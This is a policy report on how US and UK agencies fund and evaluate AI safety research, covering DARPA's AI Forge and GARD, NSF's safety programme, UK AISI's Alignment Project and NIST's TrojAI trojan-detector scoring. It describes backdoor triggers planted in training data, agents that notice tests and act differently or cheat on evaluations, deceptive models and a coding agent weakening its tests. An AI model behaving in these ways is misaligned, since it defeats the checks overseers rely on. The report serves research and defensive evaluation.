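### Money and progress

The Pentagon put the cost of AI Forge at $40 million in a press release of 8 October 2026, reproduced in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*. It did not say how many years the money covers or how DARPA and NSF share the cost. It said that a new agreement between the Pentagon and NSF covers AI Forge and a network of remotely programmable laboratories.

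DARPA first described projects costing from $750,000 to $3 million or more, but the forum capped them at $1.5 million each in the first round, not counting computing. The full $40 million would pay for 26 projects of that size. The forum's site listed 129 participating institutions in late August 2026, so most can expect to receive nothing unless the programme gets more money or funds smaller projects.

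By then the first round had closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*, and the dates of the next had not yet appeared. The site listed no active projects or published results. As of 24 October, DARPA's programme page still listed no awards and no second edition of the challenges, which would be due around the start of December.

### Where DARPA's evaluation research meets CAISI's

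The Action Plan treats the DARPA programme and the science of evaluation separately. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the passage on evaluation does not name DARPA. Yet two of the fifteen challenges are mainly about testing AI systems in general, and another is about evaluating systems that do scientific research.

One defence of this overlap is that DARPA invents methods and NIST then decides which are sound enough for general use. This defence works well for the challenge on predictive evaluation. DARPA argues that today's fixed benchmarks do not credibly predict how an agent will perform in the real world, partly because a capable agent may notice it is being tested and behave differently. It wants evaluators to deliberately disturb the agent's surroundings and watch how it fails. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro did not examine whether the scores predict performance in an actual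 office.

The same challenge includes finding ways to estimate the risk of rare but catastrophic failures, which ordinary testing handles badly. If a model's true failure rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* randomly chosen requests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *p*, testers need that probability to be at most 0.05, which takes about 3/*p* requests when *p* is small. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million therefore takes about three million requests without a failure. Even then, testers could still miss the hidden fault, because a phrase known only to the attacker may never appear in a random sample. CAISI could not solve this problem just by running more of its existing tests. Solving it requires a new method, and a university team with a year's funding is a reasonable choice to develop one.

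AI Quantified, an older DARPA programme, is an even clearer case of invention. It explores whether mathematics, combined with better measurement and modelling, can guarantee what an AI system is able to do. Unlike a benchmark score, such a guarantee would also cover untested cases, as long as its assumptions held. One common assumption is that the system will be used in conditions similar to those in which its developers measured it, and an enemy has good reason to make that false. DARPA's teams can work on the proof while NIST uses fresh data to check whether the assumption holds for a particular product. They would duplicate each other's work only if DARPA's teams also built general test sets to get the measurements their theories need.

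The defence is much weaker for the challenge on robustness benchmarks. DARPA asks for a classification of attacks, uniform metrics, benchmark suites, "standards" and repeatable tests that could support decisions to certify a system. This is close to NIST's own job. For example, an AI Forge team that built another simulated office for hijacking tests would be repeating some of CAISI's work.

Duplicate testing could still be worth funding. DARPA wants tests for military conditions, in which the attacker may be a foreign state with its own AI. A second test built independently could also expose errors in CAISI's. But the two tests could produce incompatible scores. A developer could then show military officials one robustness result and civilian buyers another, and neither group would know which to believe.

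CAISI could reduce that danger, but its role is vague. DARPA says CAISI gave guidance on the challenges, which suggests CAISI did not see them as an intrusion. The forum lists it as one of thirteen government sponsors. But Marge's diagram of the Governing Council shows only DARPA and NSF, so CAISI helped frame the questions but has no visible vote on who answers them. The published process ends with the demonstration to the council and includes no step at which NIST receives a method, tests it and decides whether to put it into guidance.

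Benchmarks need such a step more than other results do, because of the open-source rule. Publishing a detector lets more people use it, but a benchmark loses much of its value once its questions are public. An AI Forge team could publish the software that generates test cases, and another body could use it to produce a secret set. NIST has the experience to do this, but it would need money to keep replacing the questions long after the team's twelve months ended.

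## Which alignment research has no agency obliged to fund it?

AI Forge pays for research that helps the military and security agencies use AI. Alignment research has the more general aim of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. This matters as much to a hospital or a bank as to an army, but no US agency has alignment research as its main task. NSF came closest in 2023, when it started a programme on safe machine learning with help from two philanthropies.

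### A civilian programme that lasted two rounds

A learning-enabled system is a machine or service with a part that learned its behaviour from data, such as a self-driving car or a diagnostic tool. In its 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, NSF planned $20 million in funding for such systems over two years. Its partners were Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy, which recommended a $5 million grant towards the programme.

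NSF expected to make about nine awards a year. "Foundation" projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years. "Synergy" projects could receive up to $1.5 million over four years, but they had to include experiments on an actual system.

NSF wanted guarantees about the whole system rather than its learned part. A vision model that recognises 99% of pedestrians does not make a car safe, because safety also depends on the brakes, the speed and what the car does when the model is unsure. Applicants had to state their safety property in plain English, list the conditions under which it would hold, and explain how they would show that the system had it. For example, a team might claim that in dry weather and below a certain speed, a car will hit a pedestrian less than once in ten million crossings. NSF accepted that proving safety for every possible input may be impossible, so it allowed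 evidence from realistic but pessimistic test conditions instead. Michael Littman, who directed one of the NSF divisions behind the programme, told Federal News Network that software should stay safe as it adapts to new data, and called this an unsolved problem.

The programme's scope included a good part of alignment. One failure NSF wanted to prevent was "competently achieving unintended objectives", which fairly describes a misaligned system. NSF also invited methods for inspecting a model's internal logic, but it excluded research on defending systems against adversaries. The hidden-fault detector could therefore qualify if the fault had arisen by accident in training but not if an attacker had planted it, even though the detector might work the same way in both cases.

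In the first round, NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects, or about $1 million each. Most of them concern robots, vehicles, power systems or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. A University of Virginia team set out to generate rare but realistic traffic scenarios that make driving software fail, then improve the software so the failures don't recur. Only two projects focus on generative AI. Harvard researchers planned checks and fail-safes for systems like ChatGPT, with mathematical assurance that the systems would behave as intended. A team from UCLA and the University of Illinois planned algorithms to verify and enforce safety limits on what a model generates.

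These were the programme's aims, and it is too early to judge it by its results. The longest first-round grants can run into 2027, and NSF asks for a final report and a public summary within 120 days after a grant ends.

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* programme is over. Its second and last deadline for proposals was 16 January 2024, and by May 2026 NSF had labelled the programme's page "Archived".

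### What peer review favours

A researcher who missed that deadline can still apply to NSF, which supports investigator-initiated research, where scientists choose the question and NSF decides whether to fund it. At DARPA, a programme manager has to think of the question first. NSF's approach is better at finding problems that no official has noticed, but an alignment proposal now has to compete with the rest of computer science for money that NSF has not reserved for safety.

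NSF decides that competition through peer review. Under the process it described for the safety programme, a programme officer usually sends each proposal to three to ten outside experts, who judge its intellectual merit and potential benefit to society. The officer weighs their advice and makes a recommendation to a division director. NSF tries to answer applicants within six months. The two philanthropies could observe the reviews of the safety proposals, but NSF made the decisions.

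NSF asks reviewers whether an idea is original or even transformative, which leaves room for unusual work. It also asks whether the plan is well organised, the team is qualified and the proposal includes a way to assess success. A theorist who does not yet know what an answer would look like will struggle to meet the last criterion. New fields are also at a disadvantage because NSF looks for reviewers who know the subject and have no conflict of interest, and most experts in a small field have worked together.

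The first round of awards is consistent with this, since most of the projects extend established work in robotics, control and verification. But the list of winners doesn't show whether reviewers rejected more speculative proposals or whether hardly anyone submitted them.

### Four questions and five agencies

Four questions from alignment research can show whether there is a gap, with no agency both assigned and funded to do the work.

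Training can produce unintended goals in two ways. In goal misspecification, developers reward the wrong thing, as when a coding agent rewarded for passing tests learns to weaken the tests. In goal misgeneralisation, they reward the right thing, but in conditions too narrow to distinguish it from something else. For example, an assistant whose users always liked quick answers may keep answering quickly when it should stop and ask.

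DARPA describes both failures in AI Forge's first list of challenges. The agency wants models that recognise the limits of their competence and seek human help when the stakes are high. Such a model would do less damage if it had a wrong goal, but a team could build it without finding out where the goal came from. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), CAISI's counterpart, treats the cause as a separate research subject. Its *Learning Theory* is about how the course of training and a learning method's built-in tendencies shape what a model does in new situations. If researchers understood this well, developers could predict a wrong goal before they trained the model. NIST may support research that measures the problem, but the law doesn't require it to look for the cause.

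**How can people supervise systems that are more capable than they are?** Developers train many models on human judgements of their answers, which works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. Researchers on "scalable oversight" look for ways to help weaker supervisors judge the work of more capable systems. In debate, for example, two models argue opposite sides and a human or a weaker model judges, in the hope that false claims are harder to defend than true ones.

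Theorists can study such a scheme as a game. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* asks when these schemes have desirable equilibria, outcomes that no player can improve on by changing strategy alone. In a good equilibrium for debate, each model's best strategy would be to argue honestly. Resolution, a non-profit founded in June 2026 to work on alignment, points out that even if honest argument is an equilibrium, debate is useless when practical training cannot reach it.

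AI Forge comes close to this question. Its first list of fifteen challenges included scalable oversight, automated judges, and ways to test the judges' reliability, but only for AI systems that do scientific research. DARPA has since issued a second list of nine. According to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, one of the nine is to verify scientific outputs of systems that exceed human expertise. That would help with a new material or a proof, which other scientists can eventually check, but less with an agent whose actions leave no result that anyone can verify later.

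**How can testers detect deception?** The security agencies have an obvious interest in this, and it has the best coverage of the four questions. DARPA's first list included structured attempts to provoke deception and "goal drift" in agents. DARPA has also sought a testbed that places AI agents in auctions, markets and similar settings. Economists have studied human behaviour in these settings for decades, so testers would have a baseline that might help them notice an agent's unusual strategy. The testbed would use only questions and answers, so it could work on a commercial model whose internals are secret, although an agent that recognises the test could still defeat it.

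Schmidt Sciences, a private philanthropy, also offered $300,000 to $1 million for methods to detect and steer deceptive behaviour in language models, with a May 2026 deadline, according to Ohio State's *Event Recap*.

A deception detector is harder to score than the hidden-fault detector, for which NIST could keep an answer key. Researchers can train a model to deceive and test whether the detector flags it, but a model that learned to deceive on its own may do so differently, and no answer key exists for that case.

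**Who pays for theory with no near-term measure of success?** One example of such theory is work on what Resolution calls an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training method makes the chance of unsafe behaviour tolerably low if quantities such as training time and the amount of data are large enough. Theorists have such proofs for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks, which underlie today's language models. Resolution doesn't expect to prove them for neural networks either, but hopes to prove them under simplifying assumptions and then move real training closer to those assumptions.

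A team working on this might have nothing to demonstrate when an AI Forge project ends after twelve months. DARPA funds theory elsewhere, but usually with a product in view. CLARA, its programme on combining machine learning with automated reasoning, requires participants to produce open-source software, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*. The Pentagon's five-year award to the Rutgers-led team gives researchers more time, but it funds work on systems that combine learning with explicit rules rather than on whether a model's goals match its developers' intentions.

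The table compares the four questions with the agencies' tasks and programmes. "Optional" means the agency may fund the work but is not required to.

| Question | NSF | DARPA | NIST | Energy Department | IARPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes of unintended goals | Optional; dedicated programme closed | Partly: safeguards for military AI | Optional, as measurement | Outside its main tasks | Outside its main tasks |
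| Supervising more capable systems | Optional | Partly: checking scientific results | Optional, as measurement | Indirect, through AI for science | Outside its main tasks |
| Detecting deception | Optional | Partly: tests of AI agents | Optional, as measurement | Indirect, through research on evaluation | Indirect, through the reliability of analysts' tools |
| Theory without a near-term measure | Optional | Partly: where a military system may benefit | Outside its main tasks | Outside its main tasks | Outside its main tasks |

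NSF also co-leads AI Forge, whose projects appear in the DARPA column. The gap is widest for research on the causes of unintended goals and for long-term theory, and narrowest for research on deception, much of which AI Forge and the testbed could cover if DARPA follows through.

One bill in Congress would require the Department of Homeland Security to fund some of this research through prize competitions. Congress.wiki's *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* (2025) describes the proposal, by Senator Maggie Hassan, which would make $10 million available for fiscal years 2026 to 2030. The competitions would cover interpretability and resistance to attack, two of AI Forge's three original subjects. They would do little for the theorists, because a prize needs criteria for choosing a winner. The site records no progress since Hassan introduced the bill in December 2025.

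Alignment research may not need an agency that is obliged to fund it. No law makes NSF fund a particular branch of algebra, yet the government has supported pure mathematics for generations through discretionary grants. But algebra has long-established departments and plenty of reviewers, so it can survive a year of poor funding. Alignment theory had one small civilian programme that touched on it, and that programme took proposals only twice.

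### Do AI Forge, companies and philanthropists already cover it?

Someone could accept everything in the table and still think the government doesn't need to do more. AI Forge has $40 million, AI companies employ many safety researchers, and philanthropists are now making very large grants. Another government programme might only duplicate their work.

AI Forge is the weakest part of this reply. DARPA chose its challenges for their value to national security. The second list adds a theme, assurance, which concerns when people can justifiably keep trusting a system, but three of the four questions that introduce the list's themes refer to a "mission". A method developed for a military agent may well work for a hospital's, but if it doesn't, DARPA isn't responsible for adapting it.

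Companies have better access to models and computing power than anyone else, and they have strong reasons to make their products follow instructions, but OpenAI itself doubts that this is enough. It argued in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* for foundational and "uncorrelated" work outside the laboratories, in case today's dominant methods stop working as AI advances. It also said that outside teams can pursue ideas that may not fit "any one organisation's roadmap", according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. OpenAI was announcing a donation and had reason to praise the cause, but it had little to gain from admitting that a company's roadmap leaves useful work undone.

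Resolution goes further, saying that most safety research at the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. Its founders were raising money for an alternative, which is a reason to discount their description somewhat.

Philanthropy is the strongest part of the reply. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $160 million to Resolution, eight times the planned budget of the NSF programme it had supported three years earlier. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient Giving's chief executive calling the grant its biggest yet for technical AI safety. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the sum into $108 million outright and $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The process took six weeks from first conversation to final confirmation, whereas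 NSF aims to decide within six months.

The complaint about military or commercial priorities does not apply to Resolution, which exists to study alignment. The grant covers much of the theory in the last row of the table, so the United States has far more money for that work than its agencies' programmes suggest. But a single donor provides all of Resolution's initial funding and could change its priorities as freely as NSF did. Resolution also doesn't plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, which university grants pay for. It acknowledges that it may reduce these people's opportunities by recruiting senior researchers who could lead other groups. Its grant includes a small budget for supporting others, but Resolution will do most of the research itself.

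For these reasons, public money would probably add most by training new researchers and by supporting approaches that Resolution's directors do not choose.

### A government programme with alignment as its task

The British government has tried a programme for this purpose, the Alignment Project, which UK AISI launched in July 2025 with more than £15 million from public bodies, companies and philanthropists. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* gives the project two goals: to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they try to, and to design systems that don't try. AI Forge's work on containment overlaps with the first goal, while the second is alignment in the strict sense. According to The Alignment Project, its organisers also chose subjects they believed other safety researchers underrated.

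UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff scored each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team ability. They shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 projects, fewer than one in thirteen of those submitted, received grants. This suggests that demand well exceeded the money available, though it doesn't show how many of the rejected proposals were good.

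The funded projects include work that would have fitted poorly into either NSF's safety programme or AI Forge. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI. One of their subjects is "memory design". Developers may have new ways to shape an AI system's behaviour because they can make it forget what it has learned, which no employer can do with a worker.

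Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but researchers cannot easily predict which of many possible solutions an optimiser will reach. The Stanford team's alternative should reach solutions according to a known probability distribution. The team will test whether it works at a meaningful scale and whether developers can use it to steer training towards better-aligned solutions. This work directly addresses the first question in the table.

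The American and British programmes compare as follows.

| | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Safety guarantees for whole systems | Preventing harm from misaligned AI |
| Money | $20 million planned | £27 million |
| Projects | About 18 planned | 60 |
| Largest grant | $1.5 million | £1 million |
| Funder's role after the award | Reports and an annual meeting | Expert advice and computing power |
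| Status | Archived by May 2026 | Closed as of August 2026 |

UK AISI's closer involvement gives researchers expert advice, but the same institute also picks the topics, helps applicants shape their plans and runs the selection. NSF's greater distance makes it less likely that one group's views will decide what the whole field studies. The British fund also depends on donors with an interest in the results. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also backers. OpenAI said its money would not influence the selection of projects.

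The British programme has not proved more durable than the American one. On 20 February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round, which UK AISI expected to open that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. In the meantime, its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and other members of its alignment team had left to help found Resolution. The institute gave no reason for the change, so it is unclear whether the departures explain it.

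An explicit task therefore got 60 projects started, several of them on questions that no US agency is obliged to fund, but it did not secure a second round. A lasting programme would also need a budget for several years and enough staff to keep running if a few people left. The pause affects American researchers directly. Professors at US universities lead two of the three projects that UK AISI chose to illustrate the range of its grants. The Canadian and Australian governments help pay for the fund, but UK AISI lists no US agency among the fund's backers.

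## How does NIST evaluate other agencies' research programmes?

Inventors of a new safety method usually report that it works, whoever paid for the research. For about four decades, mission agencies have asked NIST to check such reports. The usual arrangement has five steps:

1. The agency sets a goal and pays several teams to pursue it.
2. NIST turns the goal into a task that software can perform and chooses a measure of success.
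3. NIST collects or builds test cases, gives the teams some of them for practice and withholds the rest.
4. The teams send in their software or its answers, and NIST scores every team by the same measure.
5. NIST publishes the scores or reports them to the agency, which can then decide which approaches deserve more money.

NIST has less at stake in the results than the research teams or the agency that funds them. Teams that graded themselves would choose the test cases, and they know best which cases suit their method. Even a scrupulous team adjusts its software until it does well on the examples it has, and then can't tell how much of its score comes from that adjustment. The funding agency also has a conflict of interest, because a programme manager who persuaded superiors that a problem was solvable would like the results to prove it. NIST is less independent of the funding agency than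 of the teams, because the agency chooses NIST as a partner and sets the programme's goal.

The National Science and Technology Council's *2020–2024 Progress Report* (2024) shows the division of labour in a table of what each agency works on. It lists DARPA under AI safety and security but not under measuring AI through benchmarks and standards. It lists NIST under both, but NIST is not the only agency listed under measurement, which also includes the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments.

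### Speech and search

DARPA adopted the arrangement for speech recognition in the 1980s. Until then, teams had mostly reported results on their own recordings, with different speakers and vocabularies, so nobody could compare the results. NIST, then still called the National Bureau of Standards, prepared common test recordings and calculated each system's word error rate, which is the number of words the system got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number the speaker said. When error rates on one kind of speech became low, DARPA and NIST moved to a harder kind, from spoken commands to newspaper sentences and then to news broadcasts and telephone calls.

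In 1992 NIST and the Defense Department started the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which does the same for search. Every team gets the same documents and search topics and returns a ranked list of documents for each topic. NIST can't have people read hundreds of thousands of documents, so its assessors judge only those that at least one team ranked near the top. By NIST's estimate, search systems became about twice as effective in the conference's first six years. Researchers at Cornell University ran successive versions of their own system on the same topics and found a similar improvement, so easier topics don't explain the gain.

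### How TrojAI tested detectors of hidden faults

IARPA's Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) programme is a real counterpart to the hidden-fault detector. A trojan is a planted fault, and a trigger is the input that sets it off. NIST gives the example of a system that reads traffic signs. To make a yellow square the trigger, the attacker adds a few training pictures that show stop signs with yellow squares on them but are labelled as speed limit signs.

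IARPA announced the TrojAI programme in February 2019, started work on it in 2020 and extended it in 2022, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). The programme was designed for a buyer who receives a finished model from someone else and cannot inspect the training data. The teams settled on two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights without running the model. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would set off a suspicious response.

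To test the detectors, NIST and its partners built 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. A badly trained model that regularly confuses two signs looks much like one with a trojan, so a detector could have scored well just by spotting poor training. The evaluators therefore tried to make every model accurate and hard to fool with ordinary deceptive inputs. They set aside another 28,235 models that were not accurate enough or were surplus.

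Most rounds had three sets of models. NIST published the training set and kept the test set on its own computers, where a team could try its detector about every 12 hours. With that many attempts, a team could fit its detector to the test set without seeing it, so NIST held back a third set to check for this.

NIST ran each detector on an isolated virtual machine without a network connection. Teams had to package their software so that it ran without supervision, which much research software doesn't do. Sending the test models to the teams would have been easier, but researchers could then have examined suspicious models by hand, and IARPA wanted an automatic tool.

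The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds covered language tasks, object detection, reinforcement learning, malware detection and finally large language models. NIST also gave teams fewer training models, since a real buyer would have few examples to learn from. Teams got 1,000 in the first round and 12 in the language model round of April 2024.

### A worked example of the scoring

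Each detector estimated the probability that each model contained a trojan. NIST first scored these estimates by cross-entropy. The loss on each model is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the detector assigned to the correct answer. The detector's score is its average loss over all models, and lower is better. A detector that gives 0.5 for every model provides no information and scores −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.693.

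Suppose the detector answers 0.5 for nine of ten models and 0.99 for the tenth, which has a trojan. The loss on the tenth model is 0.010, and the score improves from 0.693 to 0.625. If the tenth model is clean, the same answer gives the truth a probability of 0.01. The loss is then 4.605 and the score rises to 1.084, much worse than guessing. The detector would need six equally confident correct answers to make up for the mistake.

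To pass the first round, a detector had to score below 0.3465, half the score from guessing. A detector that always assigned a probability of 71% to the correct answer would have just passed. *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (TrojAI, 2020) reported that a team called IceTorch had scored 0.225 on the third, held-out set.

Under cross-entropy scoring, teams learned to avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, which protected them from heavy losses but did not help them find more trojans. NIST eventually made ROC-AUC the main measure. ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen model with a trojan a higher probability of having one than it gives a randomly chosen clean model. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The two measures can disagree. In the August 2020 round, one team had a ROC-AUC of 0.71, clearly better than chance, and a cross-entropy of 6.19, about nine times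 the score for guessing.

The change was fairer to researchers but made the scores less useful to buyers, because a buyer checking a single model has nothing to rank it against and needs a reliable probability. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024), which used TrojAI's data, describes cross-entropy as the strictly harder test.

### What accuracy did the detectors reach?

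Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition. The table shows its best results in five of the rounds.

| Round | Models in the test set | ROC-AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| Sentiment of texts, March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
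| Network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 | 0.28 |

These figures don't track progress over time the way TREC's do, because each round posed a different problem. The cross-entropy for the network traffic result is barely better than guessing would give.

The perfect score on language models is limited evidence because the test included only 12 models. If six of them were clean and a detector raised no false alarms on those six, its true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 40%, by the same reasoning as for rare failures in the discussion of AI Forge. However, the Purdue University team reports that its detector also got a perfect score on a revised version of the round, on the first attempt and without tuning, which is unlikely to have happened by luck.

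A better reason for caution is that NIST's entry rule for the language model round excluded a realistic threat. A trojan had to work at least 95% of the time when its trigger appeared, but an attacker who can try a trigger many times doesn't need it to work every time. The evaluators later collected 12 models whose trojans worked less reliably, and ran the four detectors with perfect scores from the round on these models. Results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In a similar experiment with question-answering models, though, the typical detector lost less than 0.05 of ROC-AUC.

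The image round of February 2021 showed the value of withholding the test models. Three early submissions from one group, which included Purdue and Rutgers, did very well on the training models and poorly on the withheld ones. The group would have reported a success if it had graded itself on the training models. Its next submission did worse on the training models but better on the withheld ones. The evaluators found no sign that teams had fitted their detectors to the test set through repeated attempts. However, detectors often did badly on models from a different round, even when both rounds concerned image classification.

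Removing a trojan turned out to be harder than finding one. NIST scored each repair by multiplying the share of the trojan's success that it eliminated by the share of the model's normal performance that survived. A repair that cuts a trojan's success from 100% to 20% and preserves 90% of the model's accuracy scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For language models, the best entry on a leaderboard from late 2024 scored 0.52. NIST's own sample entry, which it supplied to show teams how to package their software, scored 0.45. Part of any score is easy to get, because the average includes clean models and a program gets full marks for leaving those unchanged.

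Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing trojans is an unsolved problem. They also found that clean models sometimes develop "natural trojans", shortcuts learned from ordinary data that an attacker could exploit in the same way. These caused false alarms throughout the programme. They consider traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models, because there are so many possible inputs and triggers can be so subtle.

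The TrojAI final report concludes that the programme achieved its core objectives. IARPA's managers, the research teams and the evaluators wrote it together, so this conclusion is less independent than the scores.

### Can the method work for frontier models?

TrojAI tested detectors, and each test case was a whole model. NIST could not repeat this with frontier models, because it would need dozens of them with known faults and nobody is going to train those for a test. The largest models in TrojAI had 9 billion parameters, and even at that size the evaluators had to modify existing models because training new ones cost too much. Reese and colleagues list larger models, reasoning models and AI agents among the subjects TrojAI left open.

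The shortage of models matters much less when NIST wants to measure the model itself, because each question is then a test case and one model can answer thousands.

A bigger difficulty is that frontier models change often. A score applies to one version, so NIST has to repeat the test after every update. It also has to keep finding tasks that are worth repeating. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that, according to CAISI's draft guidance, automated evaluations work best on structured tasks with verifiable answers that remain stable over time. Speech recognition fits that description well, but much of what an AI agent does in an office does not.

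In TrojAI, NIST ran the software on government computers, where the data was held. The same arrangement would work for a privately owned frontier model only if the developer handed over its weights. Otherwise, NIST would have to send its questions to the developer's service, which risks revealing them. CAISI's research with OpenMined has not yet removed that risk.

Withholding the answers also doesn't stop a model from recognising that it is being tested, which DARPA warns agents may do, or from looking for a way around the test. NIST said in its March 2026 presentation that it had published research on how agents try to cheat on standardised evaluations. Weight analysis avoids the problem because it doesn't involve running the model, but it works worst on large, complex models.

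NIST's method therefore transfers best to tests of a model's abilities, where the model has little reason to underperform and evaluators can check its answers. It is weakest for deception and loss of control, where a model may score well only because it recognised the test.

### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

Through the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which its Information Technology Laboratory launched in July 2026, NIST is trying to test AI models in general on withheld data. Organisations can take part in two ways, according to the overview NIST (2026) published on 24 July. Data providers contribute a task and a dataset that nobody else has, and learn how leading models perform on it. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data. NIST acts as the neutral third party.

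AITE started with three tests and results from a single model. The first tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, and the evaluation period began in August. NIST plans to expand to hundreds of tasks in four phases, but has set no dates because the pace depends on its capacity and on how many organisations join.

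None of the first three tasks is about safety in the sense of control, deception or resistance to attack. A data provider could propose such a task. NIST intends to accept controlled but unclassified material, so an agency could contribute data it can't publish. NIST's *FAQs* promise the same level of protection for submitted models. That may reassure a university or a small company more than a frontier developer, whose weights are among its most valuable assets.

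AITE also has no mission agency paying teams to compete, as TrojAI did. Participation is voluntary, as it is in CAISI's tests, and NIST will publish the results with the models' names, which gives companies with weak models one more reason to stay away. Publishing the results openly is still valuable. By contrast, a White House office declined to release key documents about the government's voluntary framework for testing AI, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

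NIST warns against reading too much into AITE's scores while it has so few tasks. It gave a similar warning about TrojAI, whose leaderboard page said that scores applied only to the dataset tested. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) describes a February 2026 NIST publication that distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, its accuracy on that set is 80%. If the questions are a random sample of a larger population, its accuracy on that population could plausibly be between about 72% and 88%. AITE will report this kind of uncertainty with its scores, but a hospital can't use a model's good score on genomics images to predict how it will do on X-rays.

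In August 2026, NIST released a draft framework that helps organisations design their own evaluations for needs that shared tests don't meet, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). A hospital could use it to test a model on its intended tasks. But the hospital's results would be hard to compare with another's, and it would be evaluating its own purchase unless it brought in an outside tester.

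### Who will score AI Forge?

The published documents for AI Forge do not name an independent scorer, so DARPA and NSF will judge the work they chose to fund.

NIST could not easily fill the gap for all of AI Forge, because TrojAI needed new models and new kinds of trigger for each field it entered, and AI Forge's two lists contain 24 challenges, with only twelve months for each project. Hidden faults would be the obvious place to start, because NIST already has the testing software and several years of experience with the problem. It would still have to build new models, because it has released many of the old ones to researchers, and the new models should include trojans that work only some of the time.

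## How does defence research on attacks against AI reach public tools?

NIST tested TrojAI's detectors itself, whereas the teams in GARD, DARPA's programme on deceptive inputs, published their testing tools for anyone to use. The clearest evidence of a transition (the handover of a result to an organisation that will maintain or use it) is inside the Pentagon rather than at NIST.

### What GARD set out to do

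DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) in February 2019. DARPA (2019) gave the example of a stop sign visually altered so that a self-driving car's software read it as a 45 mph speed limit, though a human driver would still have recognised it. Existing defences protected only against attacks their designers had chosen in advance, and researchers were pessimistic about doing better. Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019) quotes DARPA's warning that defences might prove much harder to develop than new attacks.

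GARD aimed to develop a theory of why learning systems are vulnerable, defences that work against broad categories of attack, and more realistic tests. According to DARPA's *GARD*, evaluators often relied on simplistic measures that might have little to do with security.

Several teams took part. Intel and Georgia Tech led one of them in a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort, as I-Connect007's *Intel Joins GA Tech in Darpa Program to Mitigate Machine Learning Attacks* (2020) reported. Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research built shared tools, which DARPA (2021) released that December:

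- Armory, a platform that runs attacks against defences under repeatable conditions.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a software library of attacks and defences that Armory uses.
- APRICOT, a dataset for testing whether printed patches can mislead software that detects objects.
- A self-study collection of defences that Google's researchers already knew to be broken, so that others could practise finding the faults.

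Bruce Draper, who then managed GARD, argued that cryptography had improved because its researchers let other people attack their work, and he wanted the same for AI.

DARPA paid for Armory's development, but ART is older than GARD. IBM released ART as open source in 2018, according to its slides for LF AI (2020), the Linux Foundation's AI body. Draper told Air & Space Forces Magazine that GARD took the existing library and "made it better". ART's developers acknowledge partial DARPA funding on the library's download page, PyPI's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*.

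### Why weak defences look strong

As an invented example, suppose a model correctly reads 950 of 1,000 pictures of road signs. An attacker then slightly changes every picture, and the model reads only 100 correctly. The defender then compresses each picture before the model sees it, which removes some of the fine detail the attacker added, and the model reads 700 correctly. The current version of Armory runs these three kinds of test and offers this kind of compression as a defence.

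The 700 is misleading if the attacker didn't know about the compression. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs changes that survive it. Against such an attacker, the model might get only 150 pictures right.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs on which the model stays correct whatever permitted change an attacker makes:

R = P(f(x′) = y for every permitted x′).

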